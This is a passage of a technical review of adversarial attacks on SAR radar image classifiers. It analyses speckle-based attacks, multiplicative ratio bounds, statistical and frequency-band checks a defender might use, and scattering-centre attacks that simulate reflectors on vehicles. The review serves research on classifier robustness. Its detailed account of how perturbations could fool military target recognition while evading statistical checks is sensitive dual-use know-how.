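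In a window of 7 by 7 pixels with one vehicle corner at amplitude 0.80 and grass at 0.03 in the other 48, the mean is 0.046 and C_x is about 2.4. With the amplitude constant C_s = 0.52, b is 0.95 and the corner drops only to 0.76. Grass next to the corner also gets a high b because its window contains the corner, so it keeps most of its original speckle. Multiplying by a new speckle pattern then compounds the old one, and with exponential noise the relative spread there rises from 0.52 to about 1.24.

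### Speckle in the search, but not in the limit

TBAA uses fresh speckle only during the search. Its final image is the original, with its original speckle, plus an additive perturbation of at most 0.06 per pixel. The worked example in the previous section used the same limit, under which a grass pixel at 0.03 can still triple or go to zero. The Speckle-Variant Attack has the same structure inside its mask. Peng and colleagues themselves say that attacks that manipulate speckle have stayed within per-pixel norm limits.

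Redrawing the speckle during the search steers the attack away from perturbations that work under only one speckle pattern. A speckle-based limit would instead restrict which final images are acceptable, for example by allowing each pixel to change only by a ratio that speckle could plausibly produce. Without such a limit, an attack can use a perfect speckle model in the search and still return an image with statistics that real speckle could not produce.

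Wan and colleagues support their claim of concealment with SSIM, the structural similarity score. TBAA averages 0.975 on MSTAR and plain MI-FGSM 0.964, both at the 0.06 limit. Zhang and colleagues reported only 0.437 for MI-FGSM in their comparison. The two MI-FGSM scores differ far more than any two methods do within either study, so the gap probably reflects how each group scaled its images. TBAA's small advantage over MI-FGSM would fit the cancellation described above, since pixels with an unstable sign end up closer to their original values.

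A natural test is whether a perturbation found under changing speckle survives new speckle better than an ordinary one does, but Wan and colleagues do not test theirs in this way. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* suggests that the test would be informative. The study adds the same perturbation to every MSTAR image and then disturbs the result. At the second of four perturbation strengths, the perturbation fooled eight networks on an average of 62.4 per cent of images before it was disturbed. Additive noise reduced this to 60.7 per cent and multiplicative noise to 47.4 per cent. For A-ConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, multiplicative noise reduced the rate from 38.3 to 15.2 per cent. The strengths of the two kinds of noise may not be comparable, but speckle-like multiplicative noise clearly can spoil a finished perturbation.

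### An exponential law for amplitude images?

Wan and colleagues model speckle as multiplication by an exponentially distributed factor, which is correct for single-look intensity. They do not say whether their image files hold intensity or amplitude, and MSTAR images are usually prepared as amplitude. If theirs hold amplitude, the factor should follow a Rayleigh distribution, which has a relative spread of 0.52, compared with 1 for the exponential.

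Truncating the exponential doesn't fix this. A cut-off at twice its original mean lowers the relative spread to 0.76, but it also lowers the mean factor to 0.69, which darkens the image. The relative spread never falls below 0.58, however low the cut-off. The shapes of the exponential and Rayleigh distributions differ most at the dark end, where an untruncated exponential puts 9.5 per cent of pixels below a tenth of the mean, compared with 0.8 per cent for a Rayleigh distribution.

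It is also unclear which factor the program applies, because the published formula and the accompanying text disagree. The formula multiplies the filtered image by e^(−z)/(1 − e^(−a)), which is the density at z of an exponential distribution truncated at a. The text instead describes multiplying by a random draw from that distribution, which would be z itself. If the program draws z and then applies the formula literally, the factor is uniformly distributed. With a high cut-off, it ranges from about 0 to 1, so it halves the average brightness and has a relative spread of 0.58, which happens to be close to the Rayleigh value.

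The attack also applies the noise to the vehicle, where a strong, steady echo should vary by only about 7 per cent. An exponential factor removes more than 30 per cent of the echo's amplitude in about half of draws, and more than 90 per cent in about one in ten. Real speckle doesn't weaken the echo from a vehicle corner this much, but a change of viewing angle can, so this error might help the attack find changes that don't rely on any single scattering centre.

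*GeoSET* (2026), a model that translates radar images into optical ones, adds speckle to its training images. It first records whether each source contains intensity, amplitude, logarithmic values or display images, on the grounds that a single multiplicative rule does not suit all of them. It presents the added speckle only as a disturbance to build robustness, not as a simulated new acquisition. It is reasonable to require no more of noise that appears only in an attacker's search.

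Some evidence suggests that the noise need not resemble speckle. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained substitute networks on simulated vehicle images to attack eleven networks trained on real ones. They fine-tuned each substitute so that its gradient on a simulated image pointed in nearly the same direction as its gradient on a copy with additive Gaussian noise. With PGD at a limit of 16/255, fine-tuning alone raised the average success rate from 25.0 to 35.1 per cent for the first substitute, from 17.6 to 31.2 for the second and from 39.0 to 46.6 for the third. The benefit apparently comes from a gradient that stays stable when the speckle changes, and even a crude model of speckle can provide that.

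### How far TBAA's perturbations transfer

Wan and colleagues trained ten networks on MSTAR, with accuracies between 95.1 and 99.8 per cent. They also trained five of these on four classes (bulk carriers, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers) from FUSAR-Ship, a collection of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. The ship experiment is small, with 334 training images and 86 test images. The networks classify only 68 to 73 per cent of the test images correctly, so each success rate is based on about 60 ships.

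The table gives MSTAR results for perturbations computed on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. DI-FGSM, one of the rival attacks, randomly transforms the image in each round, for example by resizing it, but uses no speckle.

| Victim | MI-FGSM (%) | DI-FGSM (%) | TBAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 28.0 | 29.5 | 64.0 |
| PVTv2 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| MobileNet | 35.0 | 43.5 | 53.4 |
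| ResNet18 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| VGGNet16 | 10.9 | 21.0 | 23.5 |
| Mean of all nine victims | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.4 |

TBAA beat both MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM on every victim model here, but by widely varying margins. Against A-ConvNet, its success rate was more than double that of either rival, while against ResNet18 and VGGNet16 it beat DI-FGSM by only 2.5 points. On average, TBAA gained 19.5 points over MI-FGSM, and DI-FGSM gained 8.5. Any attack that varies its input can therefore get some of this improvement, even without a model of speckle.

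These rates also need a comparison with random noise, which Wan and colleagues do not report. Among the MSTAR networks in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, uniform random noise at the second strength fooled ShuffleNet on 72.9 per cent of images, MobileNet on 44.4 per cent and A-ConvNet on none. In the 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, random noise at 16/255 fooled the eleven networks on less than 0.2 per cent of images on average. Sensitivity to random noise evidently varies with the network and its training. The 64.0 per cent rate against A-ConvNet is therefore fairly convincing evidence of real transfer, but any noise might have produced an unknown part of the 53.4 per cent rate against MobileNet.

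### Separating the speckle from the optimiser

TBAA differs from MI-FGSM in its rule for combining current and past gradients (quasi-hyperbolic momentum), its look-ahead optimiser, which takes the trial step, and its filter with fresh speckle. In the ablation, Wan and colleagues added these parts in that order and attacked each network with a perturbation computed jointly on all the others. The success rates below are averaged over the attacked networks.

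| Attack | MSTAR (%) | FUSAR-Ship (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.4 | 45.7 |
| With the new momentum rule | 65.8 | 59.3 |
| With the look-ahead optimiser as well | 71.9 | 64.5 |
| With filtering and speckle as well (TBAA) | 77.2 | 74.0 |

On MSTAR, the filtering and speckle added 5.3 points out of a total gain of 22.8. The increase ranged from 1.7 to 10.4 points across the ten networks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the ships, the gain was 9.5 points, but more than half of it came from one victim network, AlexNet, whose rate rose from 43.9 to 70.0. Without AlexNet, the gain was 5.4 points.

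Neither figure isolates the effect of speckle. Wan and colleagues always added it last, when the other parts had already raised the success rate and left less room for improvement. They did not test MI-FGSM with only speckle added. They also did not run the ablation with a single substitute, so the rise from 28.0 to 64.0 per cent against A-ConvNet cannot be divided between speckle and the optimiser.

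The gain from the momentum rule is hard to explain too. Its running average starts at zero, and each round gives the new gradient a weight of only 0.001. With the published settings and formula, the nine earlier gradients together make up about 2 per cent of the blend by the tenth round. The current gradient therefore determines the sign at almost every pixel, so the rule can hardly steady the search in the way Wan and colleagues say it does. Either the 11.4-point gain on MSTAR has another cause, or the experiments used different constants.

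Wan and colleagues also varied the probability of redrawing the speckle from 0 to 1, with the rest of the method in place. As the probability rose, the attack succeeded less often on the network used to compute the perturbation and more often on unseen networks. This is what we would expect if redrawing makes the perturbation less dependent on one network's peculiarities, and it supports that idea better than the ablation does. But the probability controls both the filter and the fresh speckle, so the filter could account for some of the gain on unseen networks.

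On even ground, the Lee filter returns a local average. The published formula implies that the attack computes its gradient through the filter, so the gradient at each pixel becomes roughly an average over its neighbourhood, and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. TI (translation-invariant), an attack from photography, blurs the gradient in this way without using speckle. IMGS, an attack on amplitude and phase, also smooths its gradients. In the 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, TI averaged 78.7 per cent and PGD 51.9 per cent with a substitute trained on the same real images as the victims. Running TBAA with the filter but no new noise would show whether the redrawn speckle adds anything to this smoothing. Peng and colleagues also compared TI with the Speckle-Variant Attack and found that both benefited from their improved substitutes, but the comparison does not isolate the effect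 of the Speckle-Variant Attack's speckle stage.

### Does a target mask cost transfer?

The Speckle-Variant Attack uses a mask to confine the perturbation to the vehicle, because the vehicle's owner can fit reflectors to it or change its shape but has much less control over the surrounding grass. The mask also prevents the attack from exploiting MSTAR's notorious associations between class and background.

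Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, argue that an attack confined to the target overfits the substitute network. They divided MSTAR images into target, shadow and background, and used four standard attacks on VGG16 to compute perturbations for each region. They kept 100 examples per class that fooled VGG16 and tested them on seven other networks. The average transfer success was 4.9 per cent for the target, 8.6 for the shadow and 33.3 for the background. Changing target and shadow together worked better than changing the target alone. The paper labels the background "speckle", but the experiment compares regions of the image and does not vary the grain of the speckle.

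Kim and colleagues attribute this to the target holding the most information about the class, so that a perturbation there fits the substitute model's particular use of that information. A simpler explanation is the size of the regions. A tank of roughly 7 by 3.5 metres covers about 4 per cent of a full 128-by-128-pixel MSTAR image and less than a tenth of the central 88-by-88 crop, and most of the rest is background. If the limit per pixel is the same and the gradients are similar, an attacker can change the loss several times as much by perturbing the background as by perturbing the target. Kim and colleagues report no control for region size.

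One of Kim and colleagues' examples fits the simpler account. When the attack changes all pixels, VGG16 classifies an image of a 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer, as a T-62 tank with probability 1.0. When the attack changes only the target, the probability is 0.58. The target-only perturbation barely succeeds even on the network they computed it for, so its failure on other networks may be due to weakness as much as to overfitting.

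The benefit of attacking all pixels instead of just the target depended on the attack. It improved transfer by 61 points on average for FGSM and PGD, which can use the full perturbation limit at every pixel, but by only 2.2 points for C&W and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that succeeds. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting over many iterations. A simpler possible explanation is that a change that stops just past the substitute's decision boundary transfers poorly because another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place.

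Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that influence a network's decision, and found that the networks relied more on the background than on the target. If several networks have learned the same associations between class and background, a background perturbation will transfer between them. This advantage might shrink on a data set with more varied scenes. A fair test of the mask would change equal numbers of pixels in each region, include random noise as a baseline, and use images whose background is unrelated to the class.

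A mask also limits only the perturbation's location. Inside the mask, the Speckle-Variant Attack can still brighten one pixel and independently darken the next, whereas the side lobes of a reflector bolted to a real turret would extend past the mask onto the grass.

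## A multiplicative limit fitted to speckle

Attacks that redraw the speckle during their search still put an additive limit on the change to the returned image. A limit on the ratio between the changed and the original pixel value would follow the multiplicative model of speckle more closely. Lo and Patel (2020), in *MultAV*, introduced such a limit for attacks on video classifiers that recognise human actions. They took the idea from speckle in radar and ultrasound images but tested it only on ordinary video.

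### The ratio bound

In each round, MultAV changes the video x to

x_new = clip(x · α^sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))),

where the step α is slightly larger than 1. The method multiplies a pixel by α if brightening it raises the loss, and divides it by α if darkening it does. The clipping keeps the changed value x′ within the ratio bound ε_m, defined by max(x′/x, x/x′) ≤ ε_m.

With u = log x, multiplying x by α adds log α to u, and the ratio bound becomes |u′ − u| ≤ log ε_m. The derivative of the loss with respect to u is x times its derivative with respect to x, so the two have the same sign for a positive pixel. MultAV is therefore the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) run on the logarithm of the image, with an L-infinity limit of log ε_m. This limit equals 20·log₁₀ε_m decibels on amplitude images and 10·log₁₀ε_m decibels on intensity images. A pixel at exactly zero has no logarithm,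 and MultAV cannot change it.

The L2 version does not translate as neatly, because its exponent is the normalised gradient with respect to x, which differs from the steepest direction in the log image by a factor of x at every pixel. The published limit is also odd, because it caps the L2 norm of the ratios themselves at 161. An unchanged clip has a ratio of one everywhere, so its norm is the square root of its number of values. A single colour frame of 93 by 93 pixels would therefore exceed the limit without any attack, so the program presumably computes something else.

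Lo and Patel tested the L-infinity version on UCF101, a set of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. With ε_m = 1.04, α = 1.01 and five rounds, it reduced a video network's accuracy from 76.90 to 7.19 per cent. Under the same attack, the network's accuracy was 47.00 per cent after adversarial training on MultAV and 41.61 per cent after training on additive PGD at 4/255. For a variant of the network with denoising layers, the figures were 42.69 and 31.46 per cent.

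A defence trained under an additive limit therefore gives only partial protection against attacks under a multiplicative one. Lo and Patel take the gap to suggest that multiplicative perturbations are a distinct and stronger threat, but they did not report how networks trained on MultAV perform against additive attacks. A network usually does best against the attack used in its training, so the gap could be about as large in the other direction.

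### Three decibels on a radar image

On an amplitude image, a ratio of 1.04 is only 0.34 dB, while single-look speckle has a standard deviation of 5.6 dB. An attacker who wants to hide in speckle might reasonably choose a limit of 3 dB, or a factor of 1.41 in amplitude. A clutter pixel at 0.03 can then rise to 0.042 or fall to 0.021, whereas the additive limit of 0.06 allowed it to triple or fall to zero. No positive pixel reaches zero under the ratio limit, so the spike at zero in the clutter histogram disappears.

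On the vehicle, the ratio limit is looser than the additive one. A pixel at 0.80 can fall to 0.57 or rise to the top of the scale at 1. If the pixel contains a steady echo and clutter as strong as before, the fall is eleven times the standard deviation of its chance variation, compared with three under the additive limit. Zhang and colleagues call altering the background aggressively while leaving the target consistent a natural strategy. A single ratio for the whole image does the opposite in absolute terms, because it lets the brightest pixels change most.

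A 3 dB limit may leave an attacker enough room to fool a classifier. For grass with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.03, moving every pixel up or down by 3 dB changes the amplitude by 0.0094 on average, or about 2.4/255. For grass at 0.0125, the average change is about 1/255. Additive limits of this size were enough to mislead the MSTAR networks in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*. If the images there had a similar scale, an attack under a 3 dB limit should work quite well even if it changes only the grass and not the vehicle. This is only an estimate, because the changes would be distributed over the image differently than under an additive limit.

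### The closest SAR attacks

No published attack on a SAR classifier or detector appears to use a ratio bound on pixels. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) defines an adversarial example in the usual additive way. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) tests its defence against FGSM, PGD within a fixed ε, and an attack that adds scatterers to the scene.

Some attackers may have used a ratio bound without calling it one. If a laboratory gives its network images in decibels, with 60 dB between black and white, an ordinary pixel limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a 3 dB ratio bound. The effective limit therefore depends on the preprocessing as well as the attack's formula, and readers can't determine it from papers that omit the preprocessing.

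Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, come closer to a multiplicative limit, since attenuation is multiplication by a factor below one. Their attack also constrains the energy of the perturbation, but this limits the total and not the ratio at any one pixel. *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* changes the strengths of scattering centres and keeps them within the radar's dynamic range. Its average success rate over ten classifiers is 35.81 per cent. The dynamic range condition rules out echoes that the receiver could not record, but a radar's dynamic range can span many tens of decibels, so the condition does little to keep the changes within what speckle could produce.

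Researchers still use additive limits even when attacking networks built to remove multiplicative noise. In *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation*, Ran, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the multiplicative gamma model for speckle, but limit attacks on despeckling networks by the L2 or L-infinity norm of an added perturbation.

Outside radar, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) models its noise on speckle. The attacker sees only the network's outline of the nodule and may query the network up to 500 times per clip. The attack draws Rayleigh noise, smooths it with a Gaussian kernel 1.5 pixels wide, scales it to mean zero and variance one, and concentrates it near the outline. The smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise, as in a real ultrasound image, but it also averages over roughly 28 pixels,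 which makes the noise distribution close to Gaussian instead of Rayleigh.

### Too strict for speckle and too loose

A per-pixel ratio limit describes real speckle variation poorly. If two single-look images show the same even ground with independent speckle, their intensity ratio at any pixel is the quotient of two independent exponential variables. This ratio lies between 1/r and r with probability (r − 1)/(r + 1). At 3 dB, r is 2.0 and the probability is one in three, so a 3 dB bound would reject a genuine second image at two thirds of its pixels. For half of such images to pass at every one of 7,744 independent pixels, the bound would have to be about 43 dB, which is too loose to be useful.

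The same 3 dB bound also admits images that speckle would almost never produce. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging* (2022) gives the density of y = ln I for single-look intensity as

p(y) = e^(y − x) · exp(−e^(y − x)), with x = ln R.

The log intensity of single-look speckle has a variance of π²/6, or 31.0 dB². If the reflectivity R is known, the pixels are independent and the 88 by 88 pixel crop is all grass, the crop's mean log intensity has a standard error of 5.57/88 = 0.063 dB. An attacker who raises every pixel by 0.19 dB, or 2.2 per cent in amplitude, shifts that mean by three standard errors. A uniform shift at MultAV's bound of 0.34 dB would move it by more than five.

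An attacker can avoid this by raising half of the pixels by 3 dB and lowering the other half by 3 dB, which leaves the mean unchanged. But if the signs of the shifts are unrelated to the speckle, the shifts add 3² = 9 dB² to the variance, which rises from 31 to 40 dB². The standard error of the variance depends on the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are that is zero for a Gaussian. For log-exponential data the excess kurtosis is 2.4, so the standard error is 31.0·√(4.4/7,744), or 0.74 dB². The attack therefore raises the variance by twelve standard errors, and shifts of 1.5 dB would still raise it by three.

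Both tests depend on knowledge that a defender seldom has. To notice a uniform shift of 0.19 dB, the defender must know the reflectivity of that grass to within a few per cent, although it varies with moisture and season. Dividing the image by its maximum also removes the absolute level. The defender could compare the grass with an equally large untouched patch, but this raises the threshold to 0.27 dB, even if both patches have the same reflectivity. When the classifier's preprocessing divides by the maximum, shifting the whole image uniformly doesn't help the attacker either, but shifting the grass relative to the vehicle could.

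The variance test needs no absolute level, but it assumes that the reflectivity is constant. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging*, R is a random variable that describes the texture of the scene. If the true reflectivity varies with a standard deviation of 3 dB, as it might over rough vegetation, the expected variance is also 40 dB², so the test can't distinguish untouched rough ground from attacked smooth ground.

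Correlation between pixels has a smaller effect. The MSTAR processor simulated by Peng and colleagues forms more pixels than it has echo samples, so the crop has only about 3,400 independent values. This increases the standard errors by half. The threshold for a uniform shift rises from 0.19 to 0.29 dB, and the alternating 3 dB attack still deviates by eight standard errors. These figures are calculated from the speckle model, and nobody appears to have run either test on adversarial SAR images.

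### Ratio images

Since the reflectivity is unknown, a defender has to estimate it from the image. Speckle filters produce such an estimate, and researchers who work on speckle removal already check it by dividing the observed image by the filtered one. If the filter has found the true reflectivity, the quotient, called the ratio image, contains only speckle. For L looks, its intensity should follow a gamma distribution with mean one and variance 1/L.

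Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Nonlocal Shrinkage for Multiplicative Image Denoising and SAR Despeckling*, combine these conditions in one score,

Δ = |mean − 1| + |L · variance − 1| + ρ,

where ρ is the average absolute correlation of a pixel with its eight neighbours. Zero is ideal. The researchers compared thirteen filters on six sets of real SAR images from five sensors. Their own had the lowest average, 0.433, and the other twelve ranged from 0.603 to more than 140.

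The scores indicate how large an attack the filter's own errors could hide. An attack might shift each pixel of single-look grass by 3 dB, up or down at random. Half of the pixels then double in intensity and the others halve, which raises the mean by 25 per cent. If the filter returns the new local mean, the ratio image still has mean one, but its variance is 1.72, so the variance term of the score is 0.72. On unattacked images, this term averages 0.21 for the best filter of Hu and colleagues and 0.74 for the established network AGSDNet. With AGSDNet, the attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary filter error unless the defender also used the direction of the deviation. Hu and colleagues note that a filter that removes too little speckle makes the variance of the ratio image too small, whereas this attack makes it too large.

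The gamma shape adds information because the attacked grass has more very dark and very bright pixels than the exponential law predicts. In the grass, 14 per cent of pixels lie below a tenth of the mean and 7.7 per cent above three times the mean, compared with 9.5 and 5.0 per cent under the exponential law. Hu and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to their ratio images for a similar purpose, using photographs multiplied by simulated four-look speckle. Their filter gave a mean of 0.9986 and a scale of 0.237, where the ideal scale is 0.25. They warn that parts of the scene may still have leaked into the ratio image despite such agreement, because a histogram does not record where the pixels are.

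An attacker could exchange the values of pixels on uniform ground without changing the image's histogram, mean or variance. If the pixels were independent, the rearranged image would be as probable as the original under the speckle model, and no test of the speckle alone could distinguish them. A defence therefore has to use the spatial correlation between pixels.

The correlation term of the score needs adjusting here, because its ideal value is zero. If the processor described by Peng and colleagues weights all samples equally, intensities have a correlation of 0.17 between adjacent pixels and 0.03 between diagonal neighbours, so untouched speckle gives ρ ≈ 0.10. Random shifts of 3 dB reduce this to about 0.06, so the attack would improve the correlation term. Pillai, Savner and Sahoo (2026), in *Physics-Guided Self-Supervised Statistical Residual Learning for Sonar Despeckling with Improved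 Generalization*, make the related complaint that despeckling methods that assume independent pixels smooth too much or simply return their input where the speckle is correlated.

Pillai and colleagues train their own network on the logarithm of the ratio image, whose variance for L looks is the trigamma function of L. They push this variance towards a target, 0.1175 for nine looks and 0.0689 for fifteen, and the mean towards zero. A mean of zero is nearly right for their data, but it would be wrong for single-look SAR, where log speckle has a mean of −2.5 dB. A check that required a log mean of zero there would reject untouched ground and accept ground that an attacker had brightened by 2.5 dB.

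The filter can also be attacked. Ran and colleagues computed perturbations that make despeckling networks produce rapid oscillations, and report that a single attacked image can upset several networks. According to earlier work they cite, filters built without neural networks suffer little. As a remedy, they insert a smoothing step based on the heat equation at several points inside the network. Smoothing only the output blurred the image and left the oscillations in place. A defender who relies on ratio images would probably do better with a traditional filter, because a neural one would give an attacker an incentive to mislead the classifier and the filter together, though nobody seems to have tried this.

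### Random factors are a weak test

Pre-training studies (which train a general network on unlabelled images before adapting it to a task) already multiply SAR images by random factors. Liu and colleagues trained SARMAE with Rayleigh, Gaussian and uniform noise as well as the gamma noise. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such factors to choose what a network should learn to predict. It replaces the pixel values with contrasts between opposite halves of windows of up to 35 by 35 pixels, and tests how much these contrasts change when the speckle does.

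Their test multiplies the intensity by e^(σn), where n is a standard Gaussian variable and σ runs from 0.05 to 0.25. The standard deviation is at most 1.1 decibels, comparable to that of an image with 16 looks. With five draws for each of 64 images at σ = 0.25, the average difference between two draws was 0.0197 for the pixels and 0.000197 for the combined contrasts. The contrasts also drifted less than the pixels when Li and colleagues used gamma factors with two to eight looks. Part of the hundredfold difference arises because the formula applies two compressing functions that shrink contrasts on dark ground to about an eighth. The rest plausibly comes from averaging over many pixels.

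Averaging reduces the effect of random factors, but not of factors chosen by an attacker. In the largest window, each half contains 595 pixels. If the pixels are equally bright, random factors with a standard deviation of 1.1 dB change the average of a half by about 0.04 dB. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 3 dB can raise one half and lower the other, which changes the ratio between them by 6 dB whatever the size of the window. Li and colleagues do not present their test as an attack, and its results are not evidence of resistance to one.

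### Staying inside the radar's band

A radar's bandwidth and flight path determine which spatial frequencies its complex image can contain. In the MSTAR processor of Peng and colleagues, 85 by 85 of the 128 by 128 frequencies carry signal and the other 9,159 are empty. Multiplying the pixels by factors that vary from one pixel to the next moves energy into the empty frequencies. If an attacker keeps each pixel's phase but randomly raises or lowers its amplitude by 3 dB, 5.6 per cent of the energy ends up there, where an untouched image should have only rounding errors.

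The table compares the effects of several changes on even ground whose original mean intensity is one. The values are calculated from the speckle model and this band. Mean log intensity is given relative to the untouched image.

| Change | Mean log intensity (dB) | Variance of log intensity (dB²) | Mean intensity | Variance divided by squared mean | Energy outside band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
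| None | 0 | 31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All pixels up by 0.19 dB | 0.19 | 31 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random shifts of 3 dB | 0 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.72 | 5.6% |
| Complex values exchanged at random | 0 | 31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 56% |

The band limit is very restrictive for an attacker who changes only the amplitude. The attacker can choose 16,384 real factors, but the real and imaginary parts must both be zero at each of the 9,159 empty frequencies, which gives 18,318 equations. Using the same factor everywhere always solves them, but since there are more equations than factors, there is probably no other solution in general. The attacker has to change phases as well as amplitudes to obtain an image that the processor could have formed.

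A ratio bound also fits badly with the way echoes combine. Anything an attacker adds to the scene adds a complex number to each pixel, and where the original speckle is nearly black, even a faint contribution changes the ratio greatly. Suppose the grass has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.03 and a new reflector spreads side lobes of amplitude 0.003 over it. The change exceeds 3 dB at 6 per cent of the pixels if the new echo is in phase with the old one, and at 11 per cent if it is opposite in phase. Yet the result is still a possible radar image. A more sensible approach would be to let the attacker choose the 7,225 echo samples, form the image from them and apply the statistical conditions to the whole ratio image.

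The simple band check no longer works once a program has discarded the phase. The spectrum of the intensity image is almost twice as wide, 169 frequencies in each direction, and overlaps itself on a grid of 128, so no frequency stays empty. A weaker constraint remains, because the full amplitude image has 16,384 values and the echo samples contain only 14,450 real numbers. Most arbitrary amplitude images therefore can't be produced from any echo samples, whatever phases an attacker chooses. Checking this would require searching for a suitable set of phases, while a defender with the complex file only has to look at the empty frequencies.

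An attack that alters frequencies does not necessarily satisfy the condition. Liu, Li and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to SAR images and alter a single component, mainly to reduce the number of values they have to search for. In an amplitude image, this adds a ripple of equal height everywhere, so it changes dark ground by more decibels than bright ground, as the other additive attacks do.

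An attack that varies the brightness smoothly across the image could pass nearly all of these checks. If an attacker raises some patches of grass by 1 dB and lowers others by the same amount, with gradual transitions, little energy leaves the band. The local speckle keeps its distribution, and the log variance grows by only 1 dB². The filter treats the patches as real differences in reflectivity, so the ratio image stays clean. But with patches of 11 by 11 pixels, the attacker chooses only 64 factors for the crop instead of 7,744. If the slopes of the loss are equal in size but random in sign from pixel to pixel, these 64 choices are about six times as effective as random factors of the same size, compared with 88 times when the attacker chooses every pixel separately. The warping attack SRAW succeeded with only 18 numbers, so a small number of choices does not rule out success. A smooth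 multiplicative attack on SAR images has not been tested.

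## Perturbations shaped as radar reflections

The limits in the previous sections restrict how much an attacker may change each pixel. The Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which Peng and colleagues published in 2022, instead restricts the attacker to adding the simulated echoes of one, two or three small objects to the image. The attacker chooses each object's position, strength and shape, and a model of the radar determines which pixels change and by how much.

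### The attributed scattering centre model

SMGAA describes each object with the attributed scattering centre model, a standard formula for the echo of a simple metal shape. At frequency f and viewing angle φ, the echo is the complex number

E(f, φ) = A · (i f/f_c)^α · e^(−i(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)) · e^(−2πfγ sin φ),

where sinc(u) = sin(u)/u, c is the speed of light and f_c is the radar's centre frequency, 9.6 GHz for MSTAR. The angle φ runs over the arc that the aircraft covers while it collects one image, here 2.9 degrees wide. The echo of several objects is the sum of their separate echoes.

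| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | amplitude of the echo | up to that of the vehicle's brightest pixel |
| x, y | position along and across the line of sight | anywhere in the 88-by-88 crop |
| α | frequency dependence | −1 to 1, in steps of 0.5 |
| L | length (zero for a compact object) | up to 5 pixels, about 1 m |
| φ̄ | orientation: the angle from which a long object reflects most strongly | within 1.5 degrees of the centre of the arc |
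| γ | aspect dependence: how a compact object's echo varies with viewing angle | 0 to 2, in normalised units |

The object's shape determines the frequency dependence α, which is 1 for a corner formed by two or three plates, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere, and negative for waves diffracted at an edge or a tip. MSTAR's radar covers only 9.3 to 9.9 GHz, so α = 1 changes the echo's strength by just 3 per cent between the centre of the band and either end. The aspect dependence γ changes the strength by at most about 5 per cent between the centre of the arc and either end.

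Length and orientation matter much more. A flat edge one metre long reflects like a narrow mirror, and its echo falls to zero when the radar is 0.9 degrees away from φ̄. An attacker who built such an object would have to aim it at the radar to within about a degree. Peng and colleagues found that long objects fooled the networks considerably more often than compact ones, which they attribute to the fact that long objects change more pixels.

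### From the echo to a changed image

SMGAA turns the formula into an image by imitating the radar's processor. It computes the echo at 85 frequencies and 85 angles. These samples form a fan-shaped grid, so the method resamples them onto a rectangular one with coordinates f cos φ and f sin φ. It then multiplies them by a Taylor window, which gives less weight to samples near the edges. The window lowers the side lobes to 35 dB below the peak, or 1.8 per cent of its amplitude, but slightly widens the peak. The method pads the samples with zeros to 128 by 128 and applies an inverse Fourier transform to obtain a complex image, which satisfies the band limit from the previous section. Finally, it takes the magnitude of each pixel, adds the result to the image of the vehicle and clips the sum to between 0 and 1.

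The search begins with 100 random candidates. Each has a random shape, which fixes α, and a random position on the vehicle or in its shadow. In each of up to 90 rounds, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjustable parameters and moves each parameter a random distance in the direction that raises the loss. It keeps the new values if the loss rises, and half the time if it doesn't, so that the search can leave a poor local solution. If a scatterer becomes brighter than the vehicle's brightest pixel, the method scales it back. The search ends early if a candidate pushes the network's confidence in the true class below 10 per cent.

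| Network | One scatterer (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3 | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| VGG11 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8 | 69.0 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| A-ConvNet | 60.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| Average | 53.7 | 77.1 | 87.2 |

Three scatterers have at most 21 adjustable parameters, slightly more than the 18 in the warping attack SRAW. These are white-box results. When Peng and colleagues tested the three-scatterer images on networks other than the one attacked, the average success rate was 25.7 per cent.

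The starting position had a large effect. In a lighter version of the search with one scatterer, the average white-box success rate was 45.6 per cent when the scatterer started on the vehicle or in its shadow, and 20.9 per cent when it started in the background. A scatterer has the same size wherever it starts, so this result supports the view that the background's advantage in the pixel attacks of Kim and colleagues came partly from its larger area. However, the result does not measure transfer.

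### How well the scatterers survive noise and filtering

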